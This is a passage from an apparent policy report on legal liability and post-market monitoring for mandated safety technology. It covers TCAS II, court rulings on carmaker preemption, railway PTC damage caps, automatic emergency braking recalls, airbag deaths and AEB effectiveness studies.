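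The decision on how quickly to approve the TCAS II correction was almost certainly discretionary. The Überlingen families faced a second obstacle because the Act excludes injuries suffered in a foreign country. A statute that required a decision on each proposed correction within a fixed time might remove the obstacle of discretion, but a claimant would still have to show that state law would hold a private person liable for similar conduct.

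The US government does pay for operational mistakes. In December 2025 it admitted in court that it shared liability for the Washington collision of January 2025, partly because an FAA controller had not followed procedure. The FAA's actions therefore create much more liability risk when a controller makes an error during one flight than when the agency approves logic that thousands of aircraft use.

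European law is less uniform. A state that breaks EU law must compensate the people harmed only if the breach is serious enough, which is hard to show when the authority had wide discretion. The Konstanz ruling does not settle when a state is liable for approving equipment, because it concerned the control of airspace.

Certifiers who examine a particular product are easier to hold liable. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an English appeal court held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger later injured in it. In 2021, French appeal courts found a German certification company negligent in its checks on a breast implant maker that had secretly used industrial silicone.

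Private standard-setters can also be held liable. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the association after a man caught HIV from a transfusion. The association had not recommended a test that might have screened out the infected blood. The case is relevant to TCAS II because a private body, RTCA, wrote the specification that the FAA made binding. But few other courts have extended liability this far.

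The article's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. Careless inspectors can be liable, and private standard-setters occasionally can be too, but a government that chooses or keeps a poor design will rarely have to pay.

### The EU rules from 9 December 2026

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, keeps the compliance defence. Under this defence, a maker is not liable if it proves that the product's compliance with legal requirements caused the defect. The 1985 directive used the phrase "mandatory regulations issued by the public authorities" instead of "legal requirements". The shorter wording probably changes little, since the law must still have caused the defect.

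Passing a required test is no defence if the maker could lawfully have built something safer. If a product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, it is presumed defective.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes in a device or separately. Makers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they first sold the product. They lose that defence if the software is within their control and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of one needed to keep the product safe.

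This rule would help someone whose car stopped recognising pedestrians after an update. It might not have helped the Überlingen families, because their complaint concerned a weakness that existed from the start, and the rule on updates leaves the compliance defence intact. A maker could also argue that it does not control an update it is not legally allowed to install. The directive does not specify whether a maker that never applied for approval could use the same argument, so a mandate should require makers to apply.

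In other respects the directive is kinder to victims than the law in the Barcelona case:

- A court assessing a product meant to prevent damage must consider any failure to do so, which supports the Tribunal Supremo's answer to ACSS.
- The maker's liability to the victim does not shrink because someone else, such as an air traffic company, also contributed. ACSS could not have halved its payments this way.
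- A court can order a company to disclose evidence and to present it in an understandable form. Several volumes of source code might not be enough.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption.

The directive still leaves this gap, because it covers manufacturers, importers and others who supply products, but not the authorities that approve a design or the committees that write it.

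### Should the law keep the defence?

The best reason to keep the defence is that the maker had no lawful alternative. If Honeywell had installed the correction by itself, it would have broken the law, so making Honeywell pay would not have changed the design.

In an ordinary market, liability can still reduce harm in such a case by raising the price of dangerous products, so that people buy fewer of them. Under a mandate, airlines must buy the product whatever it costs.

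Courts are also badly placed to judge a shared design. A judge sees only the one collision that an earlier reversal would have prevented, whereas regulators can simulate both that kind of collision and the ones that the limits on reversals may have prevented elsewhere.

But the defence leaves victims to bear the losses from a bad rule, though they had even less say in it than the makers. It also gives makers less reason to press for a correction, although they know the product best. A maker could have used the same defence for a unit sold in 2008 as for one sold in 2001, even though everyone in the industry knew by 2008 what had happened at Überlingen.

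How unfair it is to hold makers liable for a design the law required depends on how much influence they had over the rule. Companies that make such equipment usually sit on the committees that write its standards. In the Barcelona case, ACSS said that the FAA had designed the system, but the Tribunal Supremo noticed that ACSS named Honeywell as the designer elsewhere in the same appeal. A legal requirement is a much weaker excuse for makers that helped write it or could have had it changed sooner.

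A drafter can keep the defence but attach conditions to it, as American law does for military equipment. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A mandate could adopt these three conditions and add a fourth, that the maker applied promptly for approval of any correction it had.

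Such conditions would make companies report problems, but they would not compensate anyone if the maker did everything right and the regulator was slow. Compensation in those cases has to come from another source. The United States has such a source for childhood vaccines, which states require for school. Since 1988, a federal programme has paid for certain injuries without proof of fault, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. In return, people generally can't sue makers over a vaccine's design.

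A similar levy on TCAS II would have been affordable. Without the settlements, the appeal court's awards for the 30 passengers would have come to $95 million. Spread across the roughly 25,000 units in use in 2011, that would have been $3,800 per unit. But a flat levy costs a careful maker as much as a careless one. The fund should therefore be able to reclaim its payments from a maker whose product departed from the approved design or who hid a known danger. If the regulator caused the delay, it could reimburse the fund from its own budget, which would give it a reason to decide sooner.

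## Settling who pays when the system was missing or did only the minimum

The makers of TCAS II escaped liability for its design because they could not lawfully sell a different one. Most mandates leave companies more freedom. A carmaker may build a better braking system than FMVSS 127 requires, and until the deadline it may leave the system out. If someone then dies in a crash that a better system would have prevented, a court has to decide whether the mandate is a ceiling for liability, so that compliance defeats the claim, or a floor, so that a company that met it may still have to pay for not doing more.

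### When breaking the rule is enough: the 1893 Act

In the 1880s, American brakemen often had to stand between two railway cars and guide a metal link into place as the cars came together. Many lost fingers, and some died. Injured brakemen who sued often failed, because courts held that a worker who knew of a danger and stayed in the job had accepted the risk.

The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required railways in interstate trade to use couplers that joined on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. It also required each train to have enough cars with train brakes for the driver to control the speed without help from brakemen. A railway that broke these rules could no longer argue that an injured worker had accepted the risk, even if the worker knew the car was illegal.

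The courts decided how strict the duty was. In August 1900, a brakeman named Johnson lost a hand in Utah after going between a locomotive and a dining car whose automatic couplers were of different types and would not join. A federal appeals court found no breach because each vehicle had an automatic coupler. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Johnson v. Southern Pacific* (1904), because Congress had wanted to keep workers from going between vehicles, and they still had to do so when the couplers were incompatible.

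Four years later, in *St. Louis, Iron Mountain and Southern Railway v. Taylor*, the railway argued that it had taken reasonable care of its equipment. The Court held that care was irrelevant because Congress had replaced the ordinary duty of care with an absolute duty. An injured worker had to prove only that the equipment did not comply with the rule and that this failure contributed to the injury.

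Congress had stopped railways from arguing that a worker had accepted the risk, but for a while they could still argue that he had been careless, and the same act could often be treated as either. A brakeman named Schlemmer died coupling a steam shovel that had no automatic coupler, and his widow finally lost her case in 1911 because he had raised his head despite a warning. For later accidents, a federal law of 1908 removed both defences where the breach of a safety statute contributed to a rail worker's injury. The law now also covers breaches of federal safety regulations, so a railway that breaks the PTC rules faces the same near-automatic liability to its staff. Passengers rely on state law, under which many courts treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself.

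A drafter can settle in two sentences whether reasonable care is a defence and whether a victim's own mistake reduces the claim or defeats it.

### Suing a carmaker that complied

The 1966 statute behind American car safety standards contains two clauses that seem to conflict. The U.S. Department of Justice described them to the Supreme Court in *Geier v. American Honda*. The preemption clause bars a state from having its own safety standard for any aspect of a car's performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two standards are identical. The savings clause provides that complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the judge-made law on which most injury claims rest.

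Alexis Geier was seriously injured while driving a 1987 Honda Accord that had no driver's airbag, according to Quimbee's *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co*. Honda had complied with the federal standard, which was then phasing in passive restraints (devices such as airbags and automatic belts that work without any action by the occupant). At first, only 10% of a company's new cars had to have one. Geier argued that Honda had been negligent not to install an airbag.

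The U.S. Supreme Court (2000) held, by five votes to four, that federal law barred the claim. It read the savings clause as protecting lawsuits from the preemption clause, but not from the general principle that state law gives way when it obstructs the purpose of a federal rule. A state-law duty to install airbags would have ended the mix of devices that the regulator had wanted. The regulator hoped that better designs would emerge, knew that early airbags could injure people, especially children, and feared a public backlash. In the 1970s it had accepted cars that would not start until the occupants buckled up, and they were so unpopular that Congress intervened.

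The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011) reached the opposite result on a later version of the same standard. In 2002 another vehicle hit the Williamson family's 1993 minivan head on. Thanh Williamson, who was in a rear aisle seat with only a lap belt, died. Two relatives wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The standard let carmakers choose either type of belt for that seat, and Mazda argued that a lawsuit could not take away that choice.

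All eight justices who took part let the claim proceed. The regulator had thought shoulder belts were safer and had not wanted a mix of belt types. It had left shoulder belts optional mainly because they would cost too much in that seating position. The Court reasoned that most safety rules involve some judgement about cost, so if such a judgement were enough to block lawsuits, every minimum standard would become a maximum.

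Justice Thomas agreed with the result but thought the plain words of the savings clause decided the case. He objected that the only difference from *Geier* was how strongly the regulators had wanted manufacturers to have a choice, which the judges had to infer from old documents. His objection is fair, since a company designing a car can't predict how a court will interpret the regulator's motives 20 years later. This problem is smaller if the regulator states its intention in the rule.

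### A Jeep without automatic braking

In 2015, a driver in a 2014 Jeep Grand Cherokee hit Melissa Varela's stopped car at high speed, injuring her and killing her four-year-old daughter. Chrysler made automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard on two versions of the Jeep and optional on two others. This Jeep was one of the versions with optional AEB, and its buyer had not chosen it. According to Insurance Journal's *Arizona High Court Rules Jeep Can Be Sued Over Girl’s Death* (2022), a lawyer complained that the option came bundled with a moonroof and leather seats.

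No federal standard on AEB existed yet. Chrysler argued that NHTSA had deliberately left the technology to manufacturers. It cited the agency's guidance from 2016 onwards and its refusal in January 2017 to start work on a mandate, all of which came after the crash. The trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it.

In *Varela v. FCA US LLC*, the Arizona Supreme Court let the claim proceed (Montgomery, 2022). The court reasoned that NHTSA had never decided carmakers should remain free to leave out automatic emergency braking (AEB). The agency had refused to write a rule because voluntary efforts seemed likely to bring similar benefits and a rule could take three years or longer. In the court's view, NHTSA mainly wanted AEB to spread quickly, and a verdict for Varela might help. The court relied partly on *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), in which the US Supreme Court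 let a family sue over an outboard motor without a propeller guard although the Coast Guard had decided not to require guards.

| Case | Missing equipment | Regulator's main reason for not requiring it | Did federal law bar the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Geier* (2000) | Driver's airbag | It wanted a mix of devices | Yes |
| *Sprietsma* (2002) | Propeller guard | It had too little evidence to justify a rule | No |
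| *Williamson* (2011) | Shoulder belt in an inner rear seat | The cost seemed too high | No |
| *Varela* (2022) | AEB | Voluntary efforts were working | No |

The Arizona ruling did not settle the question of defect. Chrysler could still argue at trial that the Jeep was not defective and that the inattentive driver had caused the collision.

### FMVSS 127 is mostly a floor

When NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in 2024, it called the standard a minimum and wrote that it did not intend to preempt state law that effectively demands more. A car could therefore pass every test in the standard and still be defective under state law, for example because it hardly brakes in the rain. Courts have had little chance to apply NHTSA's statement because no car has to meet the standard yet, but the Supreme Court gave weight to the regulator's own view in *Williamson*.

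In a few places the standard also prohibits designs that a court might otherwise require. Suppose a car brakes for no reason and its driver argues that the maker should have provided an off switch. FMVSS 127 forbids such a switch on most cars, so the maker could not have complied with both the standard and a legal duty to provide one. Federal law would almost certainly bar that argument, though the driver could still claim that the software was defective.

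The proposed delay to 2031 might revive the reasoning in *Geier*. NHTSA said the delay would prevent a "premature rollout" of the technology. A carmaker sued over a 2030 car could argue that the government wanted to allow time for better designs, as it had with airbags. The argument would probably fail, because nothing in the proposal discourages carmakers from complying early. NHTSA could remove the doubt by repeating its 2024 statement when it issues the final version.

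The disappointing test results for 2025 models may help carmakers more, since a company could cite them as evidence that nobody could yet do better. The claimant could respond by citing the fairly cheap car that did well in NHTSA's 2023 tests.

### The tugs without radios

A claimant who gets past preemption must still show that leaving the system out was wrong. American lawyers usually begin with *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a ruling by Judge Learned Hand for the federal appeals court in New York.

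In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather service had broadcast storm warnings by radio. Other tugs heard the warnings and took shelter, but these two had no working receiver. No law required tugs to carry receivers, and only one company routinely supplied them.

Hand held the tugs liable anyway. Common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A receiver cost little, and it could warn a tug of dangers that its crew could not see. In another case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he reduced the reasoning to a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

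*Cost of the precaution < probability of the accident × size of the loss*

The formula gives very different results for AEB and PTC. NHTSA estimates that the benefits of FMVSS 127 far exceed its cost, so a carmaker that omits AEB may find it hard to defend the decision as reasonable. The rail regulator estimated that PTC's costs would far exceed its benefits, so under this test a railway that waited for the law was not negligent. But juries don't have to follow official estimates, and many courts let them weigh other factors.

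*The T.J. Hooper* was also an easier case than most. Radio was already a mature technology, and the tugs that took shelter showed what difference a receiver would have made that day. A claimant who relies on a newer system has to prove both points through expert witnesses.

### Collision avoidance as an optional extra

The California Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to a truck in *Ortiz v. Daimler Truck North America LLC* (2025). In June 2020, a Freightliner going more than 55 mph hit Lupe Ortiz's car at a red light, killing her and her passenger. Daimler had built the truck in August 2018 without its Detroit Assurance 4.0 system, which warns the driver and then brakes. The system was an optional extra when the dealer ordered the truck that January. By August it was standard on new trucks of that model, but customers could opt out. Two experts said the system would have prevented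 the collision.

The trial court rejected the claim because an attentive driver would have stopped. The California Court of Appeal reversed, reasoning that an accident can have more than one legal cause and that the system exists because some drivers fail to brake. It compared the case to one in which a worker using a platform lift fell after forgetting to fasten a chain across the entrance. The manufacturer also sold a self-closing gate, and the worker's mistake did not end the claim.

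Daimler also asked the court to exempt collision avoidance systems from the ordinary duty of care. The court refused because the exemption would let a manufacturer leave out even a cheap and effective system. It stressed that manufacturers do not have to install these systems in every truck, but must take reasonable care in deciding whether to install one.

Daimler's list price for the system was $4,324, though a witness put the actual charge at a little over $2,000. NHTSA assumes that preventing a death is worth $11.9 million. At that value, a $2,000 system covers its cost if it prevents one death for about every 6,000 trucks equipped with it, even without counting the injuries it prevents.

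Other courts are less willing to let such claims proceed. In January 2025 a New Jersey appeal court held that an otherwise safe car is not defective merely because it lacks driver assistance that no law requires, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2025). Bowman and Brooke's *New Jersey Appellate Court Affirms Honda Summary Judgment* (2025) reports that the lower court had reasoned that Honda did not have to install every possible technology or make a car accident-proof. Few people would dispute that, but it does not settle whether a manufacturer should be liable for leaving out a cheap system that it already sells.

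Industry groups asked California's highest court to review *Ortiz*. The National Association of Manufacturers (2025) had warned that carmakers could face lawsuits for introducing a safety feature too late or only on some models. The International Center for Law & Economics supported Daimler's argument that the court had bypassed NHTSA, which was still studying the technology for heavy trucks. But NHTSA had been considering a rule since 2015, and Congress wrote the savings clause so that injured people could sue without waiting for one.

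In August 2026 the same high court held, by six votes to one, that the drug company Gilead was not liable for delaying a safer HIV drug when the existing one was not defective, according to Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court shields drugmakers from liability over delayed safer drugs* (2026). Carmakers will surely cite the decision. But Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) notes that the reasoning relies heavily on the safer drug not having finished large-scale human trials or received approval. In *Ortiz*, by contrast, Daimler's system was already on the road, and the claimants say that the truck without it was defective.

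### Who paid while railways installed PTC

A mandate with a distant deadline makes it harder to settle who pays, because lawmakers have declared the system necessary but given companies time to install it. Two accidents that positive train control (PTC) would have prevented led to large settlements. One happened at Chatsworth shortly before the 2008 law, and the other at Philadelphia shortly before the 2015 deadline.

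After Chatsworth, the commuter railway Metrolink and the contractor that employed the train's driver agreed to pay $200 million, the most that federal law allowed. Since 1997, a cap has limited what all passengers together can recover from all defendants after one accident. The judge who divided the money put the victims' losses at $320 million or more, so on average they received at most 63 cents for each dollar lost. If Congress had linked the cap to inflation, it would have been about $270 million in 2010.

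In December 2015 Congress raised the cap to about $295 million, applied the new cap to the Philadelphia derailment and required an adjustment for inflation every five years. Amtrak settled the Philadelphia claims for $265 million, more than the old cap allowed. The US Department of Transportation raised the cap to about $323 million in 2021. Another adjustment was due in 2026, and the rise in consumer prices since 2021 implies a cap of roughly $400 million.

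Neither settlement required a court to decide whether installing PTC late was negligent, and no leading appeal ruling seems to have resolved the question. The cap may partly explain this. In both accidents the driver made a serious mistake, for which the employer was liable in any case. Proving that the railway should also have installed PTC sooner would have taken years of argument and could not have raised the total payout above the cap.

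Federal rail safety law could block a claim based only on late installation, because it generally displaces state law on subjects that federal regulations cover. Since 2007, however, it has allowed claims against a railway that broke a federal standard or failed to follow a plan that federal regulations required it to make. A PTC implementation plan appears to qualify, so someone could have a case against a railway that missed the dates in its own plan, as several did. A railway on schedule could answer that it had until the deadline.

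The other obstacle concerns equipment on the locomotive. In *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products* (2012), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars state-law claims about the design of locomotive parts. A railway could argue that the PTC computer is one of those parts.

Claimants may do better to argue that the railway neglected a simpler precaution while it prepared the required system. At the curve in Philadelphia, Amtrak's older train control already slowed southbound trains. Within days of the crash, Amtrak extended it to northbound trains, like the one that derailed.

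### What to write into the law

A savings clause is usually the better choice for a performance standard, because the company decides how the system works and can improve it. Since a sentence preserving common law claims is not enough after *Geier*, the clause should also state that the law is not meant to keep manufacturers free to omit the system or to provide only the minimum. The drafter can then list the few requirements that are also ceilings, such as a ban on an off switch.

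Express preemption makes more sense when every unit must follow the same logic, as with TCAS II, but it can leave victims with nothing. Congress barred states from imposing their own requirements on medical devices, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) a patient injured by a burst catheter lost because the federal regulator had approved the design in detail. A law that takes away such claims needs a compensation fund like the one for vaccines.

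Texas takes a middle course by presuming that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the federal safety standard that applied to the risk. The claimant can overcome the presumption, for example by proving that the standard was inadequate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) reports that in 2024 the state's highest court held that proving a design defect is not enough to overcome it, and overturned a $26 million judgment against Honda. The presumption gives companies some certainty, but an injured person may have to prove that the regulator set an inadequate standard.

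The law should also cover the years before the deadline. If a company keeps to its published schedule, the law could protect it from claims based only on the missing system, but still let people sue over cheaper precautions it could have taken in the meantime.

A cap on damages makes the largest possible loss predictable, which makes insurance easier to buy. But a single cap for each accident is harshest on the victims of the worst accidents, because more people share the same sum. A cap for each person would avoid that. Some legislatures cannot adopt either kind of cap. Arizona's constitution, for example, forbids any law that limits damages for death or injury.

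An insurance duty makes sure that money is available without reducing anyone's claim. The statute that caps passengers' claims also requires Amtrak to have at least $200 million of cover for each accident, through insurance or its own funds. This is about half the present cap, so a drafter who uses both a cap and an insurance duty should make the required cover rise with the cap.

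## Checking faults and benefits once the system is in use

A lawsuit over a safety system begins after an accident and usually concerns only that accident. A regulator can act sooner and for every owner at once, but it has to learn about faults and judge how serious they are. It also has to find out whether the system prevents as many accidents as forecast. Owners can report faults, such as a car that brakes for no reason, but researchers have to infer the benefits from statistics because prevented crashes leave no record.

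### From complaint to recall

NHTSA relies on reports about cars already on the road to find most causes of false activation. Owners can complain to the agency directly. Under a 2000 law, manufacturers must also send it regular counts of complaints, warranty repairs and injury claims. If a pattern appears, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the company for data. It may then upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, a step required before it can demand a recall, according to Carrier Management (2024). Most companies recall their cars before NHTSA demands it.

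In February 2022 NHTSA began examining about 1.7 million Hondas after owners reported that their cars had braked with nothing in the way. Two years later it upgraded the case and widened it to about 3 million CR-Vs and Accords. By then NHTSA had 1,294 complaints from owners. With Honda's own records added and duplicates removed, the reports included 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system's limits. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the problem or had called it normal.

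Owners also sued Honda. The company told the jury that an imperfect system is not necessarily defective and that the manual listed the system's limitations, according to *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*. That title overstates the result, because on 31 March 2026 the jury rejected the owners' contract claims but could not agree on a claim under California consumer law, as Daily Journal reported. NHTSA's investigation was still under way after the trial, according to CarBuzz's *Honda's Phantom Braking Legal Battle Is Finally Over After Nearly A Decade*.

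By contrast, NHTSA closed its main Tesla case, a four-year investigation of 695,000 cars, on 29 June without requiring any action (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Typically, a car had slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver had pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA found no collisions. It attributed the braking to cruise control and Tesla's driver assistance, not to AEB. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and complaints to the agency fell to 19 in 2025. NHTSA added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

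Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in May 2026 because their camera software could trigger automatic emergency braking too early. Hyundai's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316*, describes the software as "conservatively tuned" to detect frontal crashes. In other words, Hyundai had accepted more false activations so that the software would miss fewer real dangers. Dealers are updating the software.

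The table compares these cases with a second Honda investigation, described in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). The Hyundai figures come from Consumer Reports (2026) and NHTSA (2026). The first Honda total comes from Carrier Management and appears to include reports from Honda as well as complaints to NHTSA.

| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Reports per 10,000 vehicles | Alleged crashes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
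| Honda CR-V and Accord | About 3 million | 2,876 | 10 | 47 | Still open in spring 2026 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 16 | 3 | Upgraded in January 2025 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 373 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 9 | 4 | Recalled in May 2026 |

Only Hyundai recalled its cars, which had the fewest reports. Those cars were nearly new, so they had had less time to draw reports than the Hondas, some of which had been on the road for seven years. Publicity also affects the number of complaints. NHTSA noticed that complaints about Tesla rose around the time of news stories and the opening of its own investigation. Complaints can therefore reveal a problem, but they are a poor measure of how common it is.

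If each recalled Hyundai drove 12,000 miles a year and braked falsely once every 100,000 miles, the recalled cars would together have about 50,000 false activations a year. The company had heard of 376 false activations. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the true rate is higher or lower than the assumed rate.

A regulator also needs a way to decide how many false activations are too many. Everyone agrees that a broken steering joint has failed, but a system that predicts collisions will sometimes be wrong even when every part works, so a dealer who calls false braking "normal" may be right. FMVSS 127 sets no maximum rate of false activations in ordinary driving. If it did, owners, dealers and NHTSA could decide whether a vehicle brakes falsely too often by comparing its measured rate with the maximum.

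### An update that went wrong overnight

Software updates can spread a fault and its correction much faster than workshop visits can. On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent an update to a limited group of cars testing new driver assistance features. The update interrupted communication between two chips when a car woke from a low-power mode, which could make the car misjudge the speed of other vehicles and brake for no reason.

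Complaints arrived the next morning. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) states that the company withdrew the update within hours and switched off AEB and collision warnings in affected cars. It sent a correction on Monday and decided on Tuesday to recall the cars. By the end of the week, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the new software. Tesla knew of no crashes.

Tesla limited the damage by releasing the update to a small group first. A regulator could require this for any change to safety software. Switching AEB off was probably sensible too, but under a mandate it would leave cars without required equipment. The law should allow a manufacturer to switch a system off in an emergency if it tells drivers and the regulator at once and restores the system by a set date.

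### When airbags killed passengers

Early airbags in the United States killed children and small adults while working as designed. The federal standard required a car to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph head-on crash into a solid wall. Only about 14% of Americans wore seat belts in 1984, when the regulator adopted the rule that brought airbags into ordinary cars, and the regulator wanted a device that would protect the rest.

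In a 30 mph crash, an unbelted man keeps moving as the car stops, so the airbag has to fill in about a twentieth of a second and be firm enough to stop him. Airbags that passed the test with an unbelted male dummy burst out at up to 200 mph, which was safe for someone sitting well back but could break the neck of anyone very close. The test included no dummies for the people who could be that close: babies in rear-facing seats, whose heads were next to the airbag; unbelted children, who could be thrown against the dashboard by braking before the crash; and short drivers, who often sat close to the wheel.

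NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags in low-speed crashes. Most of the dead were passengers, and over 90% of those passengers were children or babies. Nearly 90% of the deaths occurred in vehicles built before 1998.

Airbags saved far more people than they killed, and NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives in the United States between 1987 and 2017. But in 1997 Elisa Braver and colleagues at IIHS reported that while passenger airbags cut deaths among front passengers in frontal crashes by 18% overall, children under ten in that seat were 34% more likely to die. Monitoring reports should therefore give separate results for people the test leaves out, because an average can hide harm to them.

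Congress ordered airbags for all new cars in 1991, although the regulator, NHTSA, had known since the 1970s that they could endanger children. NHTSA established the scale of the problem by sending investigators to crashes in which a death seemed surprising. In March 1997 it let manufacturers use a less severe test of how well airbags protect unbelted adults, and they cut the force of their airbags by roughly 20% to 35%. From 1998, people at particular risk could get permission to have an airbag off switch installed.

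A new rule in 2000 added tests with dummies representing a small woman and children aged one, three and six. Manufacturers could design the airbag either to switch off when a sensor detected a child or to inflate gently. The rule also lowered the top speed of the unbelted test to 25 mph. All new cars had to comply by September 2006. These changes, together with campaigns to put children in the back seat, almost ended child deaths from airbags. Later studies found no overall increase in adult deaths.

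Some faults take years to appear. The Japanese company Takata made airbag inflators with a chemical that can deteriorate after long exposure to heat and humidity. The inflator may then explode and throw metal fragments into the car. These explosions have killed at least 28 people in the United States, where recalls cover about 67 million inflators. No crash test of a new car would have revealed this fault, so a regulator also needs to collect old equipment and test it.

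### Tyres, repairs and switched-off equipment

A federal standard applies to a car until its first sale to a user. After that, the main rule is Section 30122 of the federal vehicle safety law, which forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair businesses from knowingly making required safety equipment inoperative. It does not forbid owners from doing this to their own cars.

The Tire Industry Association wants NHTSA to explain how this rule applies to AEB. *TIA Seeks AEB Answers on Custom Tire Fitments* (Welch, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the association was preparing questions about larger tyres, changes to a car's height, recalibration and liability. The association also wants to know how the proposed checks on malfunction detection would affect work on brakes, steering and suspension.

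These questions matter because small changes to a car can make its sensor readings wrong. A car usually measures its speed from the rotation of its wheels. If the tyres are 5% larger, a car that registers 60 mph is doing 63 mph and needs about 10% more distance to stop.

Raising the front of the car by 2.5 cm tilts it by about half a degree. Suppose a camera 1.3 m above the road judges distance from the point where an object touches the ground. After this tilt, it could place a car 50 m away at 75 m or 37 m, depending on how the software interprets the change. Real systems correct for small tilts and use other clues to distance, so the error should be much smaller. But the manufacturer tested that correction on the original car, and the tyre shop usually cannot test it on the altered one.

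Ordinary repairs can also cause problems. In a survey published by IIHS in 2023, about half of the owners who had work done on crash avoidance features reported problems with those features afterwards. A mandate could oblige manufacturers to publish the limits on tyre size and ride height within which AEB still works, along with a calibration procedure that independent workshops can afford. A workshop that followed these instructions would have a defence if a customer sued.

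Trained professionals also disable safety equipment. In March 2015 the crew of a steam excursion train in England overrode the train's warning equipment, which also stopped TPWS, the British train protection system, from applying the brakes. The train then ran about 700 m past a red signal and stopped across a junction at Wootton Bassett, less than a minute after an express had passed. Investigators could reconstruct this from the train's recorder, but a regulator that only counted installed units would have counted the train as protected.

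### How much does AEB help?

The main field studies agree that AEB roughly halves crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Jessica Cicchino, IIHS, 2017) used police reports from 22 states for 2010 to 2014. AEB was often optional then, so Cicchino could compare cars of the same model with and without it.

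The Highway Loss Data Institute, part of the same insurer-funded organisation, compared insurance claims and found smaller effects, because claims include many accidents that AEB could not prevent.

The largest study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. MITRE, a non-profit, links and analyses the data. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the 2025 study covered about 98 million vehicles and drew on 21.1 million police-reported crashes.

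| Study | What it measured | Reduction with AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Cicchino | Crashes into the vehicle ahead | 50% |
| Cicchino | The same crashes, if someone was injured | 56% |
| Highway Loss Data Institute | Claims for damage to other vehicles | 14% |
| Highway Loss Data Institute | Claims for injuries to people in other vehicles | 24% |
| PARTS | Crashes into the vehicle ahead | 49% |

MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* also reports that AEB's effect grew from 46% in the 2015–2017 models to 52% in the 2021–2023 models. AEB therefore improved while no federal standard required it, though manufacturers were already under pressure from the voluntary pledge and IIHS ratings.

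The latest results, in PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026), cover conditions in which cars with AEB still crash more often than expected from their numbers. Among 495,253 crashes into the vehicle ahead, equipped cars were overrepresented on ice, snow and curves, and with older drivers. The earlier study had found that AEB prevented 52% of these crashes for drivers under 25 but only 35% for those aged 75 or more.

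Low grip probably explains much of the winter result. On ice that allows only 0.1 g of braking, a car needs 64 m to stop from 25 mph instead of 7 m, so a system that brakes at the usual moment brakes far too late. Winter conditions have little effect on the total because 98% of the crashes happened on dry or wet roads. The result for older drivers is harder to explain. PARTS could not tell whether a driver had switched AEB off, and it did not separate early versions from later ones.

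### Pedestrians in the dark

AEB prevents a smaller share of crashes with pedestrians. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) found a reduction of about 27%, but no reduction on unlit roads in the dark, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. Since most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, the systems studied probably prevented a much smaller share of deaths than of crashes.

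The PARTS estimate is only 9%, and it includes cyclists and people on scooters. The two estimates cover different crashes and vehicle models, which may explain part of the gap, but even the higher one is well below the effect on rear-end crashes.

The 2026 PARTS analysis found no statistically significant link between lighting and the share of pedestrian crashes that involved equipped cars. This is weak evidence against Cicchino's result, because the analysis had only 7,447 crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users, compared with nearly half a million rear-end crashes. A sample of that size could easily miss a real difference. The dark tests in FMVSS 127 therefore still address what looks like the biggest weakness.

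### Comparing like with like

Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) are newer on average, so they may also have better brakes and lights. People who pay extra for a safety option may drive more carefully, and some cars cover more miles than others. A raw comparison of crashes in cars with and without AEB would include the effects of all these differences in the estimated effect of AEB.

PARTS deals with mileage by counting how often other vehicles hit each group of cars from behind. A car that drives twice as far should get hit about twice as often, whether or not it has AEB. The calculation is:

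*Reduction = 1 − (equipped cars that hit the vehicle ahead ÷ equipped cars hit from behind) ÷ (the same ratio for cars without AEB)*

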